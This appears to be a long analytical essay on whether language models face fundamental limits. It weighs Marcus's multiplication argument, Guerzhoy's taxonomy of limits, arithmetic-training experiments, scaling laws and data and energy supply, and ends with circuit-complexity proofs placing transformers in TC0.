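A task is uncomputable if no program can do it, even with unlimited time and memory. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. A task is intractable if programs can do it, but the time or memory every method needs grows too fast to be practical as the problems get larger. Multiplication is neither, since calculators do it and the work grows only with the square of the numbers' length. Factoring a very long product may be intractable, since nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that none exists. Guerzhoy separates critics who assert that a task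 is uncomputable or intractable from those who say only that it may be, because the first claim needs a proof and the second is a conjecture.

Two more kinds of limit concern the network. An expressivity claim (Guerzhoy calls this representation capacity) is that no setting of the weights does the task. A learnability claim is that even if weights that do the task exist, training can't find them from a feasible amount of data. Marcus's claim about multiplication is a learnability claim, since he says the model never induces the algorithm. It is stronger than Guerzhoy's definition requires, because Marcus rules out success with any amount of data.

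The last of Guerzhoy's kinds of limit is the category error, where the critic says that the task is not a computation at all. Someone might hold that only a being who understands numbers can multiply, and that a calculator merely displays the right digits. The words "truly understand" suggest this view, but Marcus can't mean this, because he says the calculator has an algorithm that "actually computes multiplication".

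The sixth kind is a resource limit. The critic accepts that a language model could do the task, but says it would take more computing power, energy, data, money or time than anyone will have. Intractability concerns how fast the required resources grow under every possible method, whereas a resource limit compares a particular amount needed with the amount available, and either can change. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model whose written working took 46 tokens to multiply two four-digit numbers and 246 for two nine-digit ones, or roughly 3*n*² tokens for *n*-digit numbers. At that rate, two 300-digit numbers would need about 270,000 tokens, and two 1,000-digit numbers about 3 million. Someone with limited resources would have to stop at some length, although the task itself doesn't change there.

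| Kind of limit | What would establish it | What would refute it | Could more scale help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | A proof that no program does the task, and a reason to think people do that same task | One program that does it | No |
| Intractable | A proof that the cost of every method explodes, on the problems that matter | A method whose cost grows moderately | Only with small problems |
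| Unlearnable | A proof or experiments covering every practical way of training, not just the usual one | One training run that finds weights that work on new problems | Yes, if data or computation is short; not if training gets stuck |
| Beyond the network's expressivity | A proof that no weights work, for a realistic size and numerical precision | One set of weights that works | Yes, unless the proof covers every size |
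| Not a computation | A conceptual argument | Success at the task, if the claim predicts failure; otherwise only a better argument | No |
| Resource limit | An estimate of the need, and a ceiling on supply that greater efficiency would not lift | One success within the budget | Yes, since scale is what is lacking |

### Why so many arguments come down to learning

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to make a stronger claim. LeCun's argument about world models is one example, since a large enough network could in principle represent such a model. If Guerzhoy is right, critics who say "cannot" are often making a claim about training, and a new training method could prove them wrong without any change to the network's architecture.

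His sorting rules produce part of this result. He classifies claims that language models lack some mechanism as claims about learnability, because universal approximation theorems suggest that networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Claims that the models can't produce some output go under expressivity. So "language models have no algorithm for multiplication" and "language models cannot multiply 20-digit numbers" end up in different categories, although the lack of an algorithm may fully explain the wrong answers. The theorems are also weaker support than he needs. They show only that some network, possibly an enormous one, is sufficient for inputs within a bounded range. They don't establish whether a network of practical size can represent a procedure for numbers of any length.

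Some of his classifications are debatable too. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about expressivity, since they do not say that the task is uncomputable or unlearnable. But they complain that such programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax, which is at least as much about what the programs have learned as about expressivity.

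Guerzhoy suggests that Marcus's 2022 essay could mean either that current networks lack the capacity for symbolic reasoning or that such reasoning is intractable for any neural network. The second reading doesn't fit Guerzhoy's own category of intractability, which covers all computers, because Marcus recommends symbolic programs, and those run on ordinary computers. Marcus's argument about multiplication, made a year later, is about learning, so on this point Guerzhoy's general finding is better supported than his classification of Marcus.

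### How does error change with scale?

The best-known evidence on long multiplication comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems right, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew. To test whether lack of practice was the cause, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems with answers. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on step-by-step solutions, and when they kept training long after its accuracy had levelled off. Of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, 82% came with at least one mistake in the working. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen.

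This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn a general procedure from that training. We can infer little from it about other networks or other ways of training, and a fall in accuracy with length does not identify the kind of limit, since longer problems are harder under every kind.

Holding the problem fixed and enlarging the model is more informative. A steady fall in error would suggest a resource limit. In the figures that Deng and colleagues list for MathGLM, accuracy on four-digit pairs rises from 80% to 95% between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Critics often take a flat curve as a sign that the architecture is the limit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had seven models add up lists of one-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products and collapsed between 20 and 30, although the largest had about 30 times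 as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers call this a "hard architectural constraint".

That goes too far, because the seven models have much else in common besides their architecture, including broadly similar training. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer with only 117 million parameters, to multiply nine-digit numbers without error when it wrote out its working. Each of those problems involves 81 one-digit products, so attention by itself can hardly be what stops far larger transformers at 30, though the two tasks aren't identical. A flat curve makes a simple shortage of parameters an unlikely cause, but leaves open whether the cause is the design, the data or the training method.

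### Do weights that solve the task exist?

In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that for every length *n* there is a transformer that can multiply numbers of that length and output the product directly, with no written working. The number of layers is the same for every length, and the width grows only with *n*². The proof assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows slowly with the length of the input, an assumption they consider a fair model of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They also proved that if the precision is fixed at a few bits, the network must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*.

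Whether a transformer can multiply in one go therefore depends on an assumption about rounding. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that unlimited precision makes transformers much more powerful but is unrealistic, while a transformer with a fixed number of bits can't even spread its attention evenly over ever-longer texts. Anyone who claims that a task is beyond transformers has to say how large the network is, how precise its numbers are, and whether it may write intermediate steps. Dziri and colleagues made no such claim, and stated that transformers can express the tasks they tested.

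Training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Deng and colleagues found some indirectly, using a method they call stepwise internalisation. They first trained GPT-2 Small to write out all its working, then removed the working a few tokens at a time, training the network further at each stage, until it went straight from the question to the answer. The table gives the share of products that GPT-2 Small got entirely right.

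| Training of GPT-2 Small | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| On written working, which it also writes when tested | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On working that Deng and colleagues gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

When tested, the networks in the top and bottom rows both read two numbers and answer at once. They have the same design and size, so the top row's failures come from the training. The bottom row's training method also has a limit, since GPT-2 Small could no longer internalise all the steps at 11 digits. But at nine digits, a critic who had tested only networks trained on answers could have mistaken the effect of a bad training method for a limit of the architecture.

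*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines the inside of such networks to find out what goes wrong. Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on four-digit problems. Trained only on final answers, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole products, and a 12-layer version did no better. The two-layer model quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, later learned one more, and never learned the four in the middle. The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on many one-digit products and on the carries from the columns to their right.

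The same two-layer network reached 100% when Bai and colleagues gradually removed the written working. Its first layer uses attention to pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions, where the second layer looks it up. The network trained only on answers never developed this arrangement. Bai and colleagues conclude that it was stuck in a local optimum, meaning weights that no small adjustment improves, although much better ones exist elsewhere. To check this, they trained on answers again but also rewarded the network for predicting each column's running total, including the carry. It reached 99% without seeing any written working.

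Neither more training on the same examples nor more layers had enabled the network to multiply. So Marcus was right, at least about this small network, that success does not simply follow from training on more answers. But the failure came from one training method, and two other methods succeeded. Both used knowledge of how people multiply, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge about the column totals, so they don't show that a network would discover the procedure unaided.

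Language models in use make mistakes that fit this account. A transcript in *are llms any good at mental math*, an informal test, shows a model multiplying 1,234,567 by 8,901,234 and at one point giving 10,989,343,694,778. The correct product is 10,989,169,755,678, so only the first five digits and the last two were right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. A network that had only memorised examples would be unlikely to err like this, so the model seems to have learned part of a procedure.

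### Does another design succeed on the same data?

If one network fails to learn a task but a different kind learns it from the same examples, the examples contain enough information, and the failure comes from the first network's design or training. Wei (2026) made such a comparison in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. A neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same small learned rule and look only at their neighbours, learned to multiply. It had 321 parameters and trained on binary numbers of two to six bits, the largest being 63. It then multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,233 decimal digits. Transformers and Mamba, a design without attention, learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same data, but failed completely when they had to repeat the step many times on larger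 grids.

The result supports the view, which Marcus has argued for decades, that built-in structure matters, but it is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. Wei gave every network a grid that already contained all the one-digit products and trained it on the correct next state of the grid, so the network only had to learn to slide the columns together and carry. A rule that uses only neighbouring cells is well suited to that job. The transformer had a few thousand parameters and worked on a grid, not on text. The experiment shows that examples with tiny numbers can be enough for a learner with the right structure and that transformers start without that structure, but not that they could never acquire an equivalent procedure.

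### Is the result about the worst case or the typical case?

Proofs of impossibility usually concern the worst case. Feng and colleagues prove that a low-precision network whose width stays below any given polynomial gets some product wrong at some length. Their theorem doesn't specify whether that length is ten digits or ten million, or whether the network fails on most problems or on a few. A network could be subject to the theorem and still get every product anyone asks for right. Guerzhoy gives the gap between the worst case and the average case as one reason why sceptical arguments, even when he can state them precisely, are far from being proofs.

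Experiments have the opposite weakness, because the score depends on which problems the testers picked. Both 4,000 × 3,000 and 4,738 × 3,916 multiply two four-digit numbers, but the first involves only one non-zero product of single digits, 4 × 3. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits is a strong predictor of accuracy. That measure is 16 for the easy problem and 64 for the hard one, so "four-digit multiplication" doesn't describe a task exactly.

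The threshold for success also matters. By Marcus's standard, a network that gets 99% of nine-digit products right has still not learned to multiply.

### Would the argument also rule out human brains?

Some impossibility arguments would also rule out things known to be possible. Dziri and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical argument that accumulating errors may inherently limit language models at long calculations. In its simplest form, if each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that is 85% for 16 steps, 44% for 81 steps and practically zero for 1,000.

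But Dziri and colleagues also note that their propositions apply to anything that carries out the steps well but imperfectly, which includes a person with a pencil. People can still do long calculations because they check their work. In the version of the argument for steps that build on one another, *c* is the highest chance of getting back to the right value after a mistake, and in the long run the probability of being right cannot exceed about *c*/(*c* + ε). Dziri and colleagues take *c* to be tiny because a wrong value seldom turns into the right one by accident, but checking can make *c* much larger. If checking catches and repairs half of the mistakes, an error rate ε of 1% gives a ceiling of about 98%. The low ceiling therefore applies to systems that don't check their work, and whether language models can check reliably is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

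The comparison also helps with results about what networks can do without written working. Hardly anyone can multiply two nine-digit numbers at a glance, but nobody concludes that brains are incapable of multiplication, because people can do it on paper. Likewise, a network's failure at a task without written working doesn't show that it is incapable of the task.

Guerzhoy applies the test to language as a whole. A critic who argues that no physical process can feasibly produce a system with human-level language relies, openly or not, on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But physical processes on Earth did produce people, who are such systems. Guerzhoy concludes that either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident, and he would sooner doubt the conjecture. The point about worst cases allows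 a third explanation, that the problem may be intractable in general even though the instance evolution faced was not. Under any of these explanations, the critic has not proved that engineers must fail.

The test doesn't rule out narrower arguments. A claim that a network can't learn some ability from text, for example, wouldn't imply that humans lack that ability, because brains don't learn from text alone.

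### How current models multiply

Small models that must answer immediately are still poor at multiplication. In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-2B got 67% of problems with one- and two-digit numbers right but only 27% of those with two three-digit numbers. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 3% of the three-digit problems right. Larger models were not always more accurate, since a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters did slightly better overall than the one with 2 billion.

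The strongest models do far better. *LLM Mental Math*, a later round of the informal test, gave 67 models seven multiplications, five times each, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had got all 35 right. In the earlier round, average accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest product to zero on the hardest. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 got no nine-digit products right, even when it wrote out its working. Seven fixed problems are a weak test, though. The product of two numbers with such tidy digits may well be in a model's training text, so random numbers would be better.

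A language model that uses a calculator or a few lines of code only has to pass on the two numbers correctly and copy the result. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for larger calculations.

Marcus's claim about language models on their own is still open in one respect, because none of these experiments shows a transformer that learned from answers alone to multiply numbers of any length. Each network that Deng and colleagues trained learned to multiply numbers of a single length. To refute Marcus, someone could train a bare network on the answers to multiplication problems of up to ten digits and test it on random pairs of 20-digit numbers. If it got them all right, it would be hard to argue that it was only generalising from similar examples.

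## Limits of computing power, energy and data

Marcus's claim about multiplication concerns what models can learn through training. Other sceptics accept that language models keep improving with scale, but expect the text, electricity or money to run out before the models are good enough. To test this claim, we need to know how much of each resource a given improvement requires and how much will be available.

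### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss, L, measures how badly the bare network predicts text after pretraining. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text.

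Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can only train a larger model by using less text. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters.

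The constants in their formula were off, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Their formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had used 20 for Chinchilla. The refitted formula agrees with the 20:

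L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.0815 and the text term is 0.0752, which gives a loss of 1.974. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by 100 takes 10,000 times as much computation and lowers the two terms to 0.0164 and 0.0139, and the loss to 1.848. The network's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.8%. By this formula, no amount of scaling would raise it above 16.2%.

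The same calculation with the unrounded original constants gives 1.921 and then 1.750. The second figure is below the refitted floor of 1.817, so whether such a model is possible depends on which of the two fits to the same experiments is used. The experiments stopped at roughly 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and any prediction for a model hundreds of times larger depends on the curve keeping its shape. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly extrapolates better.

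### Why the floor is not a ceiling on ability

Text is partly unpredictable. No reader, however intelligent, can know the digits that follow "My new phone number is". Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a loss above zero, and E is an estimate of that loss for one collection of text. A network that reached it would predict this text as well as possible, which might take a great deal of knowledge and reasoning. The fitted E may also include loss from patterns that transformers can't learn at any size, because the fit can't separate this from the unpredictability of the text. The minimum loss matters less once developers train a model by reward, since a correct proof earns the reward whether or not its wording was predictable.

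The loss is also a poor guide to when a skill will appear. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and the probability a network gives the right token in those places rises from 1% to 99%. The network has nearly mastered the skill, but its average loss has fallen by about 0.0005, far too little to notice on a curve.

A steady improvement can also look sudden if testers count only perfect answers, because errors compound in tasks with many steps, such as long multiplication. On a task with 20 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 99% raises the share of perfect answers from about 1% to 82%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other complications, including tasks on which larger models do worse and "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples starts to generalise only after much more training. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling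 Data-Constrained Language Models* that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks.

### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They started from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, each with some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and about four bytes per token. This gave roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to train on and that developers could usefully repeat it up to about five times, which made the supply equivalent to around 400 trillion tokens of fresh text.

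The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would probably find other data or learn to use less, and did not conclude that progress would stop.

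The refitted scaling law suggests that beyond 400 trillion tokens, more text of the same kind could hardly improve average prediction. The part of the loss that depends on the amount of text is about 0.01 at that point, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. More text might still teach rare skills that barely affect the average.

### Power, chips and money

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run could get by the end of the decade. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could use 10% to 40% of the available supply. It measured the size of a run in operations, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 of them.

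| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays between steps that cannot run in parallel) | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

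Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was likely to be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower numerical precision to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. That is several times what an aluminium smelter uses but about 0.5% of US generating capacity.

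Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that training computation for leading models has so far kept growing fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's peak demand, and that a single training run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030. The largest US power plant produces about 7 gigawatts, so developers would have to link several sites.

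Spending and equipment are also growing, though shortages and delays make this harder. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned 75% more for 2026. It also describes shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and long waits for grid connections.

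Computation can't keep growing fivefold a year, because the computing power of new AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading developers have outpaced chip growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that once they use most of the supply, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply does, and that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Developers have also made training runs longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers will probably reach around 2027. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress like that of the past few years might take decades.

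This forecast of a slowdown is plausible, but it doesn't support a claim of "never", because a model that needs 30 more years of growth at the slower rate would still be built.

### Ways around the limits and what they cost

The easiest way to cope with a shortage of text is to repeat it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff's team that repeating text and adding computer code can make up for the loss of up to 75% of the text. But repetition can't make a text worth more than about 3 to 15 times its length. Using private messages and social media posts would add perhaps a year and a half's supply, but it would seriously harm privacy. Paying people to write more would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing all day could produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

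Language models can write far more text than people can, but if a model is trained repeatedly on such text, its own writing may become less varied and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Training on model-written text works best where a program can reject bad output, as in mathematics and programming.

Reward training on checkable tasks needs no human-written solutions, but it does need a checker, and developers must pay for a very large number of attempts. How much ability this training adds is not settled. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that it may mostly bring out what the network already learned from text, in which case the supply of text would still limit what it can achieve.

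Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can replace some of its training, but the developer then pays for the extra computation on every hard question instead of paying once for training. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) quotes International Energy Agency estimates of about 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 for one that involves reasoning. Answering questions also uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that answering questions took about a quarter of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and now takes close to half or more.

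Efficiency gains relax several limits at once. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that one of these methods, the Chinchilla rule, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for Google's much larger PaLM. At 2.5-fold a year, ten years of efficiency gains alone would roughly equal the 10,000-fold increase in the worked example. But finding better methods takes computation too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that companies spend more on computation for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models than for final training runs.

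### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling laws rule out reliable language models. If error falls in proportion to N^−α, where N is the amount of resources used, cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, a standard random-sampling method in physics, has an exponent of 1/2, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times the resources, which scientists already find burdensome. For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which is slightly more favorable than the values OpenAI published in 2020. A tenfold improvement then takes 10 billion times the resources. With OpenAI's exponent for computation, 0.05, it takes 10^20 times as much computation. Starting from a run of 10^26 operations, that would equal 50 quadrillion runs of the size Epoch AI thinks feasible by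 2030.

They also suggest why the exponents are so small. A network can learn only by turning inputs with a regular distribution into outputs with a less regular one, and if extreme values are common in the output distribution, averaging out the errors takes far more data. Larger data sets also contain more correlations that arise by chance. This explanation is a hypothesis, and they concede in an appendix that a network's outputs need not have many extreme values. They define a wall as the point where adding resources makes accuracy worse, and language models have not hit one.

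The figure of 10^20 depends on a formula with no floor, in which the loss can fall to zero. With a floor of 1.82, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.82, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 could not be cut to a tenth. A fairer target is a tenth of the part above the floor. By the refitted law, that takes about 750 times the parameters and 540 times the text, or roughly 400,000 times the computation. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach this in about eight years, although they would need nearly twice the effective stock of human text. On this measure, OpenAI's and DeepMind's results differ by 14 orders of magnitude, although Coveney and Succi write that DeepMind's later work conveys essentially the same message as OpenAI's.

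The larger problem is that loss is not the error rate on a task. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often has no consequences. On some tasks, the error rate falls much faster than the loss. MathGLM's error rate on four-digit multiplication fell to a quarter with 20 times as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.1, the same reduction would have taken about a million times as many parameters.

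A system built around the model can do better still. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker recognises every correct answer. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is 0.8^*k*, which is below 1% after 21 attempts and falls about tenfold with every ten more. This doesn't help if the model has no chance of success or if nobody can check the answer. The Lean-checked proofs of autumn 2026 came from systems that combine a model with a checker. Coveney and Succi restrict their analysis to plain language models, and they recommend letting a model propose ideas for other components to evaluate. Their argument is serious for a model used alone that has to be right the first time in a field without a checker, but it doesn't cover language models in general.

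### Has pure scaling failed?

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) concluded from the industry's results that "pure scaling has not worked". He wrote in February that companies had spent about half a trillion dollars on the idea that more data and more chips would be enough for artificial general intelligence. His main example was Grok 3, which had 15 times the computation of Grok 2 but still made elementary mistakes, such as telling him about an earthquake in Montana that never happened and failing to label the parts of a bicycle. He also cited Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who had said that scaling laws are empirical observations and not physical laws.

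Later evidence supports the narrow version of this claim. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had seen, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Coveney and Succi similarly report that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which relied on sheer size, brought no substantial gain in mathematics or science. Grok 4's rivals may have had better training methods, so these cases show that size wasn't enough by itself, though it may still have helped.

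However, the claim is about the past and doesn't show that pure scaling could never have worked. Developers switched to combining pretraining with reward training and more computation when answering, so nobody has tested pure scaling by pretraining a model with 10^29 operations.

Language models have also kept improving. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines scores from many tests, rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Marcus had called computation at answering time "the next big thing" and expected it to help for a while with some problems, though he doubted that it would do much where answers are hard to verify. He also predicted a major market correction, "possibly soon", but gave no date, so the prediction can't yet be shown to be wrong.

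### When the cost is too high for anyone

Ten times the resources usually brings a noticeable improvement, but almost none when the work a task requires grows exponentially with its size. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work.

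Suppose the task is to write out every move, and each move takes only one operation. Then 10^26 operations, about the size of a recent training run, are enough for 86 discs. The 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030 are enough for 97, so 2,000 times the computation adds only 11 discs. A real language model would need far more than one operation per move. A model of Chinchilla's size that used ten tokens per move could solve at most 56 discs with the larger number of operations. No foreseeable gain in efficiency would make it possible to write out the solution for 300 discs, which has more moves than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is therefore safe to predict that no language model will ever do so, but the same prediction is equally safe for people and every other machine.

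The same model could write a short program that generates the moves for any number of discs, because only the full list of moves is long. Coveney and Succi give a physics example in which changing the method avoids exponential growth in computation. Simulating a system on a grid with ten points along each dimension takes 10^*d* points in *d* dimensions, so 30 dimensions would already exceed the budget for 2030. Monte Carlo methods concentrate on the regions that matter, and today's supercomputers use them to simulate 100 molecules in 1,200 dimensions. A critic who argues from exponential growth therefore has to show that it applies to every method a language model could use, including any program it could write.

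## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

A proof can cover every possible setting of a network's weights, while an experiment tests only the networks that somebody has trained. A proof could therefore, in principle, establish that language models will never do something. Researchers have proved several limits of this kind using circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that sorts problems by the circuits that can solve them. Most of the proofs apply to a transformer that has to answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

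### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its one input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a chosen number *k* of its inputs are 1, so it can check whether more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

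Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a method that works for every length needs a family of circuits. TC0 contains the problems that a family of threshold circuits can solve when the depth is the same at every length and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. They can still multiply, divide and sort, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes, so membership in TC0 can't explain why language models struggle with long multiplication.

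### Turning a transformer into a circuit

The first results, proved by Michael Hahn in 2020, were limits on simplified transformers with hard attention, in which each position reads only from the position with the highest score. These networks can't even determine whether most of the bits in a long string are ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, called the restriction unrealistic. An ordinary transformer combines information from many positions, so it can determine the majority by averaging.

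Merrill and Sabharwal assumed only that the numbers inside the network are short. For an input of *n* tokens, each number may have a few times log₂ *n* bits, and log₂ *n* is about 20 for a million tokens. Real networks mostly use 16 or 32 bits. Under this assumption, a threshold circuit can replace the whole network, layer by layer:

- Most operations in a layer involve only one or two of these short numbers. A number with 2 log₂ *n* bits has just *n*² possible values, about a million for a 1,000-token input, so a circuit can contain a complete table of results. Looking up an entry takes a depth of 3, with NOT gates, then an AND gate for each row of the table, then OR gates that assemble the answer.
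- Attention also adds up contributions from all *n* positions. No table of reasonable size could cover so many numbers at once, but a threshold circuit can add them at some constant depth *s*.

Each layer needs three rounds of table look-up and two sums, and reading the input takes one more look-up. A transformer with *d* layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*d*. This depth does not depend on the input length *n*, so any problem the transformer solves is in TC0.

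The proof holds for any weights, so no data, training method or reward can take such a network out of TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because the same parallelism makes training on trillions of tokens practical.

### What lies outside, and on what conditions

If a problem lies outside TC0, every transformer of this kind gets some input wrong. To find such problems, researchers compare TC0 with classes that contain it. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input length. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.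 Each class includes the one before it, and if TC0 is smaller than one of them, these transformers can't solve the hardest problems in that class in a single pass.

| Problem | Conjecture needed to exclude it |
|---|---|
| Tracking shuffles of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solving a system of linear equations exactly | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence | TC0 ≠ P |
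| Deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | None |

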